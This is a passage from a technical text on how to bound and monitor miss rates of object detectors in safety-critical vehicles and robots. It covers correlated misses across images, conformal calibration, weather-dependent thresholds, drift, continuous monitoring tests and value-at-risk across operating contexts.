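Suppose that 1% of signs are undetectable in every image, and that the network misses the others in 9.1% of images, independently. The average miss rate per image is

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.091 = 0.10,

so the network meets its per-image requirement. The system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of 12 images. For an ordinary sign, the probability of 7 or more misses is 2.7 × 10⁻⁵. An undetectable sign is always missed, so the miss rate per sign is

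0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 0.01.

This is 50 times the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and 200 times the rate that the independence formula predicts.

The usual improvements would barely lower the miss rate per sign. If the system required only one hit instead of six, or processed 100 images instead of 12, it would still miss 1% of signs. If developers retrained the network until it never missed an ordinary sign, the miss rate per image would fall from 10% to 1%, but the miss rate per sign would stay at 1%. To meet the limit, they would have to reduce the share of undetectable signs to about 1 in 5,800.

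A test report that gives only the miss rate per image doesn't show this problem, but the same data can. Suppose the test set contains 2,200 signs with 12 images each, or 26,400 images. About 22 signs would be missed in all 12 images. If misses were independent with a rate of 0.1, the probability of this would be 10⁻¹² per sign, so even one such sign would be strong evidence against independence. Testers should therefore report how many signs had no misses, one miss, two misses and so on.

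### Measuring the link between images

Real signs are rarely either ordinary or undetectable. A more general model gives each sign its own miss probability P, which applies independently to each of its images. The miss rate per sign is then the average of the binomial formula over all values of P:

P(miss) = E[Σᵢ₌₇¹² C(12, i) Pⁱ (1 − P)¹²⁻ⁱ].

The example with undetectable signs is a mixture of two values, 1 and 0.091. If P instead follows a beta distribution, the number of misses per sign follows a beta-binomial distribution. Bakbergenuly and Kulinskaya (2017), in *Beta‐binomial model for meta‐analysis of odds ratios*, explain that the extra spread in such a model can be read as a correlation within groups. Here this is the correlation ρ between any two images of the same sign. For an average miss rate μ, the beta distribution has parameters

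a = μ(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − μ)(1 − ρ)/ρ.

With μ = 0.1 and the 6-hit rule, the results are:

| Correlation ρ between images | Miss rate per sign | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.9 |
| 0.05 | 2.2 × 10⁻³ | 11 |
| 0.09 | 6.8 × 10⁻³ | 34 |
| 0.20 | 2.6 × 10⁻² | 130 |
| 0.50 | 7.3 × 10⁻² | 360 |

A correlation of 0.01 uses up nearly the whole safety margin. In the example with undetectable signs, the correlation is 0.09, so after one missed image, the probability of missing another image of the same sign is 18% instead of 10%.

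Testers can estimate ρ from data grouped by sign. With k images per sign, the usual estimator is

ρ = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (k − 1) MSW).

MSB, the mean square between groups, is k times the variance of the signs' individual miss rates. MSW, the mean square within groups, is the average variance among the images of one sign, counting a miss as 1 and a hit as 0. In the example, MSB is about 0.180 and MSW about 0.082, which gives ρ = 0.098/1.08 = 0.09. Medical researchers use the same method for patients in one clinic or residents of one district. *Neighborhood clustering of non-communicable diseases*, a study in northern Tanzania, notes that it also works well for yes-or-no outcomes. Some software instead reports a correlation on the log-odds scale, which does not belong in the table above. *Analysing cluster randomised controlled trials using GLMM, GEE1, GEE2, and QIF* also gives the formula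 for that correlation.

The estimated correlation can easily be too low. *Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient* notes that the estimator is biased downward. A bigger problem is that undetectable signs are rare. A test with 100 signs has a 37% chance of including none of them, and the estimated correlation would then be close to zero.

Even the correct value of ρ does not determine the miss rate. With the same average and the same ρ of 0.09, the mixture gives a miss rate of 1.0% under the 6-hit rule and the beta-binomial model gives 0.68%. If one hit in 12 were enough, the mixture would still give 1%, but the beta-binomial model would give 3.4 × 10⁻⁶, about 3,000 times less. A modest test could not reliably tell the two models apart, so a fitted model is useful for planning a test or spotting a problem but is weak support for a guarantee.

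### How many tests a video contains

The correlation also shows how much a set of images is worth. For estimating the average miss rate per image, N images in groups of k are worth about

N / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.09, the 12 images of a sign are worth 6. Filming the same sign for longer adds little, because the value can never exceed 1/ρ, or 11 independent images.

Motro and Ghosh's evaluation recordings contain 8,307 labelled views of vehicles, but these show only 281 different vehicles in 10 scenes. If two views of the same vehicle had a correlation of 0.5, the set would be equivalent to about 540 independent views. Views from the same scene also share the weather, the street and the sensor's condition. If any two views from one scene had a correlation of 0.2, the set would be equivalent to about 50 independent views.

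Random splits of video data hide this weakness. If developers randomly divide the images into calibration and test sets, most signs will appear in both. The miss rates on the two sets will then be close, even if the sets contain too few signs to represent the operating domain. Splitting by sign, or better still by airport, gives a more realistic result.

### Bounds without independence

One way to avoid modelling the link between measurements is to assume the worst case. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund et al., 2020) does this for a car that brakes for stationary objects. The car measures the distance to the object several times as it approaches, and one sufficiently short measurement triggers the brakes, so a collision requires every measurement to fail. However the measurements are linked, the probability of this is at most the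 failure probability of the most reliable one. With 12 measurements that each fail 10% of the time, the probability of a collision could therefore be as high as 0.1, whereas multiplying the failure probabilities, as independence would allow, gives 10⁻¹².

The upper end of the range can show that a system is safe, and the lower end can show that it is unsafe. The lower end assumes that errors in different images are independent, but errors in neighbouring images tend to occur together, so a system that fails its target even under this assumption would do no better in practice.

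A similar argument works for the sign detector. At a miss rate of 0.1, the network misses an average of 1.2 of a sign's 12 images. The system misses a sign only if the network misses at least 7 of its images, so it can miss at most 1.2/7, or 17%, of signs. This is higher than the 10% it would miss if all 12 images always failed together, because 7 failures are enough. For this argument to guarantee the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴, the miss rate per image would have to be below 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, about 860 times stricter than Pai's requirement.

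The worst-case method needs only one image from each approach, which makes the sampled images nearly independent. The choice of image must not depend on the sensors' output. If testers sampled an image whenever the system estimated an object was near, they would leave out the objects it failed to detect. For a limit of 1 failure in 1,000, Vaicenavicius and colleagues calculate that a detector with half that failure rate needs 15,922 samples to have an 80% chance of passing at 92% confidence.

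For the sign detector, demonstrating the stricter per-image limit would take about 25,700 signs without a miss, even with one image from each. Testing the 6-hit rule directly takes fewer signs, 14,978.

### Making the encounter the unit of testing

The direct test is also simpler. Testers run the complete system, including the 6-hit rule, on each approach and record the approach as confirmed or missed. They apply the exact binomial bound to these outcomes. Detections in the 12 images can be correlated in any way, because the test never multiplies per-image probabilities.

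The drawback is that all the images of a sign count only once, so finding enough different signs is harder than recording enough video. The 14,978 approaches would contain about 180,000 images. For the much weaker per-image requirement, Hoeffding's inequality gives 26,393 independent images, and a camera running at ten images a second could record that many in under 45 minutes.

Encounters can be correlated too. If an aircraft passes the same 40 signs at one airport 15,000 times, the test provides much evidence about those signs but little about others. If 1% of all signs are undetectable, there is a 67% chance that the 40 include none of them. When fog or darkness affects many encounters at once, testers need the methods for contexts described in later sections.

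### When the robot changes what it sees

Unlike an aircraft approaching a sign, which follows much the same path whether or not the detector works well, a mobile robot chooses its path according to what it detects. This creates a further problem that Dixit and colleagues call closed-loop distribution shift. Enlarging the detector's boxes changes the robot's routes, so the camera views the furniture from other angles and distances. The detector may be less reliable in those views, and more recordings of the old routes would not help.

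*Perceive with Confidence*, the method of Dixit and colleagues, avoids the problem by requiring the boxes to be right from every viewpoint, including those on routes the robot never takes. In each calibration room i, engineers know where all the obstacles are. They run the detector from a fixed set S of viewpoints and find the smallest margin that would have prevented every miss:

Uᵢ = min {q : Aᵢ ⊆ Bₛ,ᵢ + q for every viewpoint s in S}.

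Aᵢ is the space occupied by obstacles and visible from s, and Bₛ,ᵢ + q is the detector's boxes expanded by q on every side. If the detector draws no box on a chair, q has to be large enough for a neighbouring box to cover the chair, so one bad viewpoint determines the score of the whole room.

The main experiments used 400 calibration rooms and 2,000 viewpoints. The detector's roughly 800,000 outputs become 400 scores, one for each room. Scores from different rooms are independent, even if the views within a room are strongly linked. A conformal method selects a margin from the sorted scores. For ε = 0.15 and 99% confidence, the margin must be large enough for all but 43 of the 400 rooms. A guarantee that held only on average over calibration sets would allow 59 exceptions.

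### Moving with oversized boxes

The rooms measured 8 m by 8 m and contained one to five chairs. The resulting margin was 0.75 m, enough to turn a chair 0.6 m wide into an obstacle 2.1 m wide. A baseline that limited the miss rate averaged over rooms and viewpoints needed only 0.05 m. Most views were evidently good, and the larger margin was needed to cover the worst ones.

The robot can still move because it combines the free space from all its views. It can do this because, if the boxes are large enough from every viewpoint, any spot that appears free in one view is free. The blocked area shrinks quickly as the robot walks, and a planner rejects any movement that could make a collision unavoidable.

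Combining views this way also makes an average guarantee insufficient, because a single bad view can mark part of a chair as free space for the rest of the run. In 100 new simulated rooms, the baseline made this mistake in 54% of runs and collided in 14%. *Perceive with Confidence* had no such mistakes and no collisions.

Dixit and colleagues also changed the planner to put ten times more weight on the remaining distance to the goal. The baseline's misses rose from 54% to 64% of runs, although its collisions fell from 14% to 2%. With the worst-case margin, misses rose from 0% to 2% and there were still no collisions. A low collision rate can therefore depend on the routes the planner happens to choose, and a later software update could change those routes.

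A 2025 extended version of *Perceive with Confidence*, by Mei, Dixit and colleagues, tests a simpler alternative that enlarges boxes more when the network is less confident. With this method, 67% of runs had misses, compared with 7% for the calibrated margin.

### Thirty real rooms

The team then tested a real four-legged robot in 30 layouts, each with four to eight chairs of types not used in calibration. The margins came from simulation.

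| | *Perceive with Confidence* | Average-based baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.73 m | 0.02 m |
| Runs without a collision, 30 layouts | 90% | 50% |
| Collisions at higher speed, 15 layouts | 20% | 66.7% |
| Goal reached at higher speed | 53.3% | 33.3% |

The baseline missed part of an obstacle in all 30 of its runs. Mei and colleagues report that their method reduced such misses by 93.3%, which leaves two runs with a miss. The robot collided in three runs, so at least one collision must have had another cause, such as imprecise movement. A guarantee for perception covers the whole robot only if the planner and the controls also work as assumed.

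The comparison with the baseline is convincing, but the runs are weak evidence for the 15% limit. Three collisions in 30 runs give an upper bound of 24% on the collision rate, with 95% confidence. In the faster trials, the robot walked at 1.5 m/s instead of 0.4 m/s and collided in 3 of 15 layouts. This 20% rate is above the limit, but a robot that exactly met the limit would do at least as badly about 40% of the time. The guarantee depends mainly on the 400 simulated rooms and their similarity to real ones.

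A failure in 15% of rooms would also be far too many for most safety-critical uses. To lower the limit to 1 in 1,000 with the same 99% confidence, the method would need at least 4,603 calibration rooms, and with exactly that many, the margin would have to cover the worst room. The 0.73 m margin already narrowed real passages from about 1.8 m to roughly 0.4 m, so a much larger margin could leave the robot unable to move.

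### What the guarantee rests on

Obstacles have to stand still because the robot never takes back space it has marked as free, so the planner would not detect a person who steps into that space. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) notes this limitation and studies robots moving among others that react to them. When one robot becomes more cautious, the others change their behaviour, and it predicts their movements less accurately. Binny and Dixit therefore repeat the calibration with data from each new version of the robot until the margins settle.

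This process provably converges if each change in behaviour leads to a smaller change in the next round. That is plausible when the others adjust smoothly, but less so when a small change can make someone stop or turn back. In simulations with two or three robots, the method raised success rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods. However, it deals with errors in predicting movement and does not limit how often a detector misses moving people.

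The planner also has to build its routes from the sampled viewpoints, because the guarantee covers only those. In Mei and colleagues' simulations, the robot reached its goal in 90% of runs with 2,000 viewpoints but in only 47% with 1,050, probably because the planner found fewer routes. More viewpoints give the robot more freedom of movement, but they also give the detector more chances to fail during calibration. Images taken between the sampled viewpoints have no formal guarantee, although they will often resemble images from neighbouring viewpoints. To cover errors that change over time, such as intermittent glare, the sample would also have to include the time of each view.

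Finally, the calibration rooms have to resemble those in which the robot will work. The team used depth measurements because these differ less between simulation and reality than colour images do. All the obstacles were chairs, so the guarantee does not extend to glass tables or cables on the floor. Even a small change can raise the required margin, which went from 0.75 m to 1.10 m when Mei and colleagues turned the simulated chairs to random angles and used more viewpoints. Boxes aligned with the walls fit a rotated chair badly, and replacing them with a detailed map of occupied space let the robot reach its goal much more often without any collisions. A robot that kept the 0.75 m margin in such rooms would have had no valid guarantee, and its original calibration data would not have shown the problem.

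## Handling conditions that vary or change

Suppose a detector misses 5% of hazards by day and 30% at night. If 10% of encounters happen at night, its overall miss rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5%. If the operator adds night shifts and the nighttime share rises to 40%, the overall rate doubles to 15%, although the detector has not changed.

A test in the original mix does not reveal this. A tester who runs 1,000 independent encounters, 100 of them at night, can expect about 75 misses, which would give an upper bound of 9.0% on the miss rate with 95% confidence. The true rate exceeds that bound once more than 16% of encounters are at night. A higher confidence level would hardly help, because δ does not account for a change in the mix.

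### Choosing which mixes the bound covers

If condition i makes up a share wᵢ of encounters and has a miss rate pᵢ, the overall miss rate is Σᵢ wᵢpᵢ. The tester can state the shares, limit them to a range or leave them unspecified. The table shows the resulting claims, each with 95% confidence, for 45 misses in 900 day encounters and 30 misses in 100 night encounters.

| Claim | Data needed | δ for each bound | Result |
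|---|---|---|---|
| The tested mix, with 10% night | A random sample from that mix | 0.05 | 9.0% |
| Day and night separately | Enough encounters in each condition | 0.025 | 6.6% by day, 40% at night |
| Any mix with up to 40% night | The same, plus a reason to rule out more night driving | 0.025 | 20% |
| Any mix of day and night | Enough encounters in each condition | 0.05 | 38% |

Claims that require both bounds to hold need the usual correction, which divides δ by the number of conditions. A single bound that covers any mix of conditions doesn't need this correction. The miss rate for a mix is a weighted average of the rates for its conditions, so it can't exceed the rate for the worst one. The highest of the separate bounds therefore covers every mix, and it can fail only if the bound for the worst condition is too low, which has a probability of at most δ.

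The same reasoning applies to a pass-or-fail claim that every condition meets one preset limit. If the tester claims nothing unless all ten distance bins pass, 29 hazards per bin are enough, rather than the 51 calculated earlier for a detection function. A tester who wants to report whichever bins pass still needs the correction.

For a miss-rate limit of 1 in 1,000 and five conditions, a claim about one stated mix of the conditions requires 2,995 encounters without a miss. A claim about any mix requires that many in each condition, or 14,975 in total, and a separate claim for each condition requires 4,603 in each, or 23,015 in total. A detector whose miss rate is one-fifth of the limit has a 55% chance of passing one zero-miss test of 2,995 encounters, but only a 5% chance of passing all five. Allowing three misses in 7,750 encounters per condition raises its chance of passing all five to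 about 69%.

Rare conditions take the most effort to test. If fog accounts for 1% of driving, a random sample needs about 300,000 encounters to include 2,995 in fog, so testers have to seek fog out. Combining conditions also multiplies the number of cases to test. For example, four types of weather, two light levels and three types of road make 24 combinations. The bound applies to any mix of the listed conditions, but not to an unlisted condition such as a dust storm.

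### Why no method can cover every input

Day and night are coarse categories, and a bound for every exact situation would be more reassuring. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The predictions could be right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25. Each patient would prefer a 95% guarantee for people with exactly their age, history and symptoms.

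Without assumptions about the data, a method can guarantee this only by giving useless answers. Images vary almost continuously, so a calibration set almost never contains the exact image that comes next. Unless similar images can be assumed to give similar results, the calibration data provide no information about whether the detector will fail on that image. A method that has to work for every possible distribution must therefore allow for the worst case at almost every input. The doctor's predicted ranges would be infinitely wide on average, and an alarm would have to sound for nearly every image.

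Barber and colleagues also examined a weaker requirement, 95% accuracy in every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of the population. A crude solution is to raise the overall accuracy to 99.5%. This works because an error rate above 5% in a tenth of the population would by itself push the overall error rate above 0.5%. They proved that no distribution-free method can do substantially better. For the taxiing aircraft's sign detector, this approach would require an overall miss rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, which would take about 150,000 encounters without a miss to demonstrate, instead of 15,000.

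Estimating the miss rate in one exact situation runs into the same obstacle. That rate is a conditional mean (the average of hits and misses given the input), and *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) notes similar impossibility results for conditional means.

The results are so severe because "every subgroup" includes absurd ones, such as the set of all images the detector misses. Useful guarantees become possible if engineers name a limited list of groups in advance, but a more complex list requires more data, and the engineers have to justify their choice of groups.

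### A weather study on real road images

Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) show how large the drawbacks of separate guarantees for each type of weather can be. They used YOLOv8x, a large public network, without retraining it, and chose thresholds by conformal risk control, aiming to miss at most 20% of the objects in an image on average. They used two datasets. DAWN contains real traffic scenes in fog, rain, sand and snow, and they repeated the calibration on 200 random splits of it. BDD100K is a much larger collection of driving images, which they divided by weather and time of day.

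| Images | Threshold | Objects missed | False alarms per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAWN, fog | One for all weather | 25.1% | Not stated |
| DAWN, each type of weather | Separate | 18.8–19.4% | 1.6–6.2 |
| BDD100K, night | Set on clear days | 28–36% | Not stated |
| BDD100K, night | Separate | Within the 20% target | 43–117 |

With a single threshold, the miss rate in fog exceeded the target in 98% of the splits, so the failure was not due to an unlucky split. Using a separate threshold for each condition met the target in all of them. At night, however, this produced 117 false alarms per image, and a vehicle that treated each one as an obstacle could not move. Calibration shows how many false alarms result from meeting the target but does not reduce that number.

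Part of the reason is that the network missed 11–18% of objects even with the threshold at 0.001. A target miss rate of 20% leaves little room above that minimum, and no threshold could meet a target of 10%. Even a 20% miss rate is far too high for a safety function.

The datasets are also small. DAWN has 889 usable images: 256 in fog, 243 in sand, 203 in snow and 187 in rain. Even if the 187 rain images were independent and the detector missed nothing in them, they would show only that the miss rate is below 1.6%, with 95% confidence. The guarantee is weaker than that because it holds only on average over calibration sets.

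Separate thresholds also require the vehicle to know the weather while driving, and the methods Taylor and colleagues tried for estimating it from the camera could not isolate fog. Separate bounds for one fixed threshold avoid this problem, since only the test data need weather labels. Another solution is to use the lowest of the separate thresholds everywhere, which meets the target in every listed condition but causes more false alarms in conditions that could have used a higher threshold.

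Taylor and colleagues propose a different rule, in which the user states how many false alarms, λ, are worth accepting to avoid one miss. If a box has a probability p of being real, keeping it adds 1 − p expected false alarms, and dropping it adds p expected misses, which count as λp false alarms. The system should therefore keep the box if p ≥ 1/(1 + λ), which is 9.1% for λ = 10. Using a separate threshold for each type of weather made almost no difference to the total of false alarms and weighted misses, which was between 0.98 and 1.03 times the total for a single threshold. This is consistent with the earlier result, because a rule that minimises this total can accept many misses in fog. The estimated probabilities were also too low in fog, where 17% of the boxes near the 9.1% cut-off were real. A miss guarantee for this rule is still only planned.

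### Controlling the miss rate within groups

Separate calibration divides the data into groups that don't overlap, but an image taken on a rainy night belongs to both "rain" and "night". Blot, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Adaptive Conformal Risk Control*, let the threshold vary with the image X so that

E[h(X) · (L − ε)] ≤ 0

for every non-negative function h in a chosen class, where L is the loss on the image. If h is 1 for all images, this is the ordinary guarantee on the overall average. If h is 1 for night images and 0 for others, the average loss at night is at most ε. The class can include functions for both night and rain, and all images then contribute to one joint calibration. The guarantee for rainy nights as such requires a separate function for that combination, since a low rate on dry nights could otherwise compensate for a high one on wet nights.

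Such a guarantee also holds when the mix of groups changes, as long as conditions within each group stay the same. If the share of night images rises from 10% to 40%, each night image counts four times as much and each day image two-thirds as much. This weighting is another function h in the class.

When nobody knows which groups matter, the method can learn them. Blot and colleagues trained a second network to predict how low each image's threshold must be, then used that network's internal features to define the class. On images of polyps, with a target of finding 90% of polyp pixels, the method found 90.6% on average. The share of marked pixels that were polyp rose from 39.5% with a single threshold to 45.7%. On images of fire, the method found 89.8% of fire pixels, and the share of marked pixels that were fire rose from 36.3% to 40.3%.

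Learned groups reduce false alarms well but are a poor basis for a safety case. An assessor can check whether a list of groups includes wet nights, but can't interpret a list of 1,024 network features in the same way. Regularisation, which keeps a flexible threshold from fitting the calibration data too closely, also adds a term to the guarantee. Calibration and future images must still be exchangeable, so a new camera or a new city can invalidate the guarantee.

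### Calibrating when conditions drift

Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, drop the exchangeability assumption by giving each calibration case a weight between 0 and 1, with higher weights for cases that resemble the next one. If the weights add up to W and R is the weighted average loss, the method uses the highest threshold at which

W/(W + 1) · R + 1/(W + 1) ≤ ε.

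The expected loss on the next case is then at most

ε + Σᵢ vᵢdᵢ, where vᵢ = wᵢ/(W + 1).

Here wᵢ is the weight of case i, and dᵢ is the total-variation distance between the distribution of the data in their actual order and their distribution after case i and the next case are swapped. Total-variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the data are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero and the usual guarantee holds.

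Nobody knows dᵢ in practice, because it depends on the future distribution. Even if it were known, the bound could be very loose. If the night share rises from 10% to 40% and nothing else changes, dᵢ is 0.3 for every case. With equal weights and a target of 7.5%, the guaranteed limit on the miss rate rises to about 37.5%, although the detector in the opening example would miss only 15%. The bound is this loose because it must also hold for a detector that never misses by day and always misses at night. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the corresponding result for ordinary, unweighted conformal risk control.

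The weights can still reduce the miss rate. Farinhas and colleagues ran a simulation with ten possible labels per case and a target of missing at most 20% of them. When the data changed abruptly at two points, ordinary conformal risk control missed 24.6% on average, and the weighted version missed 19.6%. When the data drifted gradually, the figures were 22.5% and 18.2%. These are averages over time, so the miss rate can exceed the target just after an abrupt change.

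Quick adaptation also rules out strict targets. In the simulation, a case's weight fell by 1% with each time step. If every step supplies one calibration case, the weights add up to at most 99, so the term 1/(W + 1) is at least 1% however much data the developer collects. Meeting the sign detector's limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ requires weights that add up to at least 4,999, so the method would have to average over thousands of signs and would react slowly to change. The method also needs the true answers for recent cases, which a vehicle in service does not have.

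### Finding misses in service

Taylor and colleagues point out that a miss leaves no trace at run time, so an operator needs another source of truth to count misses. False alarms are easier to notice because they often make a vehicle stop or swerve unnecessarily, which test drivers report (*Failing to Learn*, 2017).

Later images provide the easiest way to find missed objects. A car that the detector misses at 80 m may be easy to detect at 30 m, and software can then trace it back through the recording. *Once Detected, Never Lost* (2023) does this with lidar data by following each tracked object from its last scan to its first and then extending the track further into the past. *Exploiting Playbacks in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for 3D Object Detection* (2021) also fills gaps in the middle of a track. These methods reveal late and interrupted detections, but not hazards that the detector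 never detects.

A different sensor can reveal some of the objects that one sensor misses. *Failing to Learn* looks for missed objects by combining tracking with images from a second, stereo camera. *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities Without Ground Truth* estimates each sensor's reliability by comparing five sensors with overlapping views, and checks the results against lidar and human labels. The method is meant to learn from ordinary fleet data, because field tests come closest to real use but rarely provide the true state of the surroundings (*Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth*, 2023). Comparing sensors works badly when one cause, such as heavy fog, blinds them all.

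People can label recordings, but they also overlook hazards. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022) shows an example in which people did not label a motorcycle close to an automated vehicle because the motorcycle was visible only briefly. The paper's method runs another detector over the recordings and flags objects that this detector tracks consistently but people left unlabelled.

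Software can also help select which images to check. *LFA* (2026) trains a monitor to flag images in which the detector has missed at least one object. Earlier monitors predicted an image's average precision, which can be high even when the detector has missed an object. The flags are only predictions, and labelling only flagged images distorts the measured miss rate, so the operator also needs a random sample.

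*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a small labelled sample with automatic labels for many other cases. Suppose automatic labels indicate a miss rate of 0.30% over 100,000 encounters. In a random sample of 2,000 other encounters, people find a miss rate of 0.60%, while the automatic labels indicate 0.25%. The corrected estimate is 0.30% + (0.60% − 0.25%) = 0.65%. This estimate is right on average even if the automatic labels are poor, and good labels reduce its random error. Methods that use no true labels depend on assumptions about the model, which Zhang and colleagues consider difficult to validate. The paper's experiments did not include object detection.

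### Tests that allow continuous checking

An operator who recalculates an ordinary 95% bound every week will eventually raise a false alarm about a good detector, because each check adds another chance of error. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, confirmed this in a simulation with up to 100 checks. The ordinary bound's error rate quickly exceeded the permitted 10%, while a bound designed for continuous checking stayed within that limit.

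Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, describe such a test as a bet. A gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets repeatedly that the miss rate is above ε. After t encounters the stake is

M = (1 + b₁(z₁ − ε)) × … × (1 + bₜ(zₜ − ε)),

where z is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, and b is the size of the bet, chosen before each result. If the miss rate never exceeds ε, no strategy can make the stake grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The operator can therefore check after every encounter and raise the alarm when M reaches 1/δ.

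For ε = 1 in 1,000 and b = 2, each miss roughly triples the stake and each hit reduces it by 0.2%. With δ = 0.05, the alarm goes off when the stake reaches 20, which happens after three misses in the first 150 encounters or four in the first 700. The alarm takes about 390 encounters on average if the true miss rate is 1 in 100, and about 2,600 if it is 3 in 1,000. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) similarly finds that the expected delay shrinks as the harm grows. For the sign detector, the test would need about 13,000 signs, or 6,500 flights, to detect a tripling of the miss rate. Such a test is therefore much better at catching a sudden collapse than a modest decline.

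A long good record slows the test further. After 10,000 encounters with the miss rate exactly at the limit, the stake has typically shrunk to about 0.0001, and if the miss rate then jumps to 1 in 100, the alarm takes about 1,400 encounters to trigger. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every step and raising the alarm when any test does. The guarantee then becomes an average of at least 1/δ steps before a false alarm. With δ = 0.05 that is only 20 encounters, so the operator would need a far smaller δ, such as 1 in 100,000.

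Their own test compares a lower bound on the miss rate in service with an upper bound on the original rate plus a tolerance. It therefore detects harmful changes, whereas many other monitors detect any change in the images. They added three levels of fog to a standard set of small photographs and allowed the error rate to rise by 5 percentage points. Only the thickest fog was consistently harmful. On handwritten digits, shifting the image sideways looked harmless to people but reduced the network's accuracy the most, so a monitor that judged changes by their appearance would have ranked them wrongly.

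The test also works if labels arrive late, but it cannot raise an alarm before they do. δ limits only false alarms, so the absence of an alarm does not show that the detector is safe. To support a claim of safety, the operator needs an upper bound on the miss rate in service. Monitoring each important condition separately, with a share of δ for each, is also sensible because good results by day can hide a decline at night.

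### What a software update does to the evidence

A change in how images are processed can invalidate old evidence even if the network is not retrained. When Taylor and colleagues used published code to process eight images at a time instead of one, the average precision of the same YOLOv8x network fell from 45.1 to 10.7. The code did not remove the padding around images of different sizes, so the boxes landed in the wrong places. The same fault probably explains some of the very large boxes in the study by Andéol and colleagues, which reported boxes enlarged 3.9 times in one configuration. Taylor and colleagues needed to enlarge boxes only 1.3 times when they processed images one at a time.

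An operator should record the whole processing chain with each miss-rate bound, restart the in-service test after an update, and keep results from different versions separate. Running the new version on stored, labelled encounters is a quick check for faults introduced by the update. The results support a new bound only if the developers have not used those encounters to improve the detector and the images would have been the same with the new version in control.

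The second condition can fail even if only the threshold changes, because a vehicle that brakes earlier records different views. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, study this effect for credit decisions, where a bank's lending rules change how its customers behave. They start with the safest threshold and relax it in steps, collecting new data after each one. A new threshold is acceptable only if

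observed loss + sampling margin + τ × (change in threshold) ≤ ε.

The constant τ must exceed the rate at which the data change in response to the threshold. That rate is usually unknown, so engineers must choose τ from their knowledge of the system. If τ is 0.5, changing the threshold by 0.1 adds 5 percentage points to the calculated loss. A change of only 0.0004 would add 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is the sign detector's entire limit. At such small miss rates, testing the new version directly is more practical than adding a margin to the old results.

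## Measuring bad contexts with value-at-risk and related measures

Bounding the miss rate separately for each condition is practical only when there are few conditions. A railway with 300 level crossings, six kinds of weather and three light levels has 5,400 combinations, too many for any test programme to cover. Testers can instead sample contexts at random and describe how the miss rate varies among them.

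Let M be the miss rate in a randomly drawn context, where the chance of drawing a context equals its share of all encounters. The average of M is then the overall miss rate.

### Four summaries of the same contexts

Banks describe uncertain losses with measures that also suit miss rates. For a chosen share of contexts β, such as 90%, the main ones are:

- mean = E[M]
- VaR(β) = the lowest level m for which P(M ≤ m) ≥ β
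- CVaR(β) = 1/(1 − β) · ∫ VaR(u) du, with u running from β to 1
- maximum = VaR(1)

Value-at-risk (VaR) is the miss rate that a share β of contexts stay at or below. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average miss rate in the remaining contexts, where miss rates are highest.

The following invented example has 20 contexts, each with 5% of the encounters. The figures are misses per 1,000 encounters.

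| Contexts | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 8 on clear days | 12 each | 1 each |
| 5 on rainy days | 14 each | 2 each |
| 3 at dusk | 16 each | 4 each |
| 2 on clear nights | 20 each | 20 each |
| 1 on rainy nights | 22 | 30 |
| 1 in night fog | 24 | 200 |

Each detector's 20 rates add up to 300, so both have a mean of 15. The 90% VaR is the 18th-lowest rate, and the 90% CVaR is the average of the two highest.

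| Measure | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 15 | 15 |
| 90% VaR | 20 | 20 |
| 90% CVaR | 23 | 115 |
| Maximum | 24 | 200 |

The detectors would look equal in a report that gave only the mean and the VaR, although detector B misses one person in five in night fog. Its VaR would still be 20 if it missed everyone there. CVaR and the maximum both reveal the problem. But the maximum depends on a single context, however rare, and no random sample can rule out a rarer context with a higher miss rate.

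The results also depend on β. At β = 95%, the VaR is 22 for detector A and 30 for detector B, and each detector's CVaR equals its maximum. Testers should therefore fix β before they see the results.

### Why 59 contexts are enough for a 95% VaR

Suppose testers draw n contexts independently and know the miss rate in each. A random context has a miss rate below the 95% VaR with a probability of at most 0.95. The probability that all n rates are below it is therefore at most 0.95ⁿ, so the highest sampled rate reaches or exceeds the VaR with a probability of at least

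1 − 0.95ⁿ.

If n contexts are sampled independently, the probability that at least one has a miss rate at or above the 95% VaR is at least 1 − 0.95^n. This bound is 94.9% for 58 contexts and 95.2% for 59. The highest miss rate among 59 contexts is therefore an upper bound on the 95% VaR with 95% confidence, whatever the distribution of miss rates.

The highest rate may be far above the VaR, especially if the sample includes an extreme context. With a larger sample, testers can use a lower-ranked rate as the bound. The table gives the number of contexts needed for 95% confidence.

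| Share of contexts β | Highest rate | Second-highest | Fourth-highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 76 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 153 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 773 |

This is the exact binomial bound applied to contexts instead of encounters. The contexts, like the encounters, must be independent. Testers who visit one level crossing on 59 nights sample many kinds of weather but only one place.

### Bounding the whole distribution

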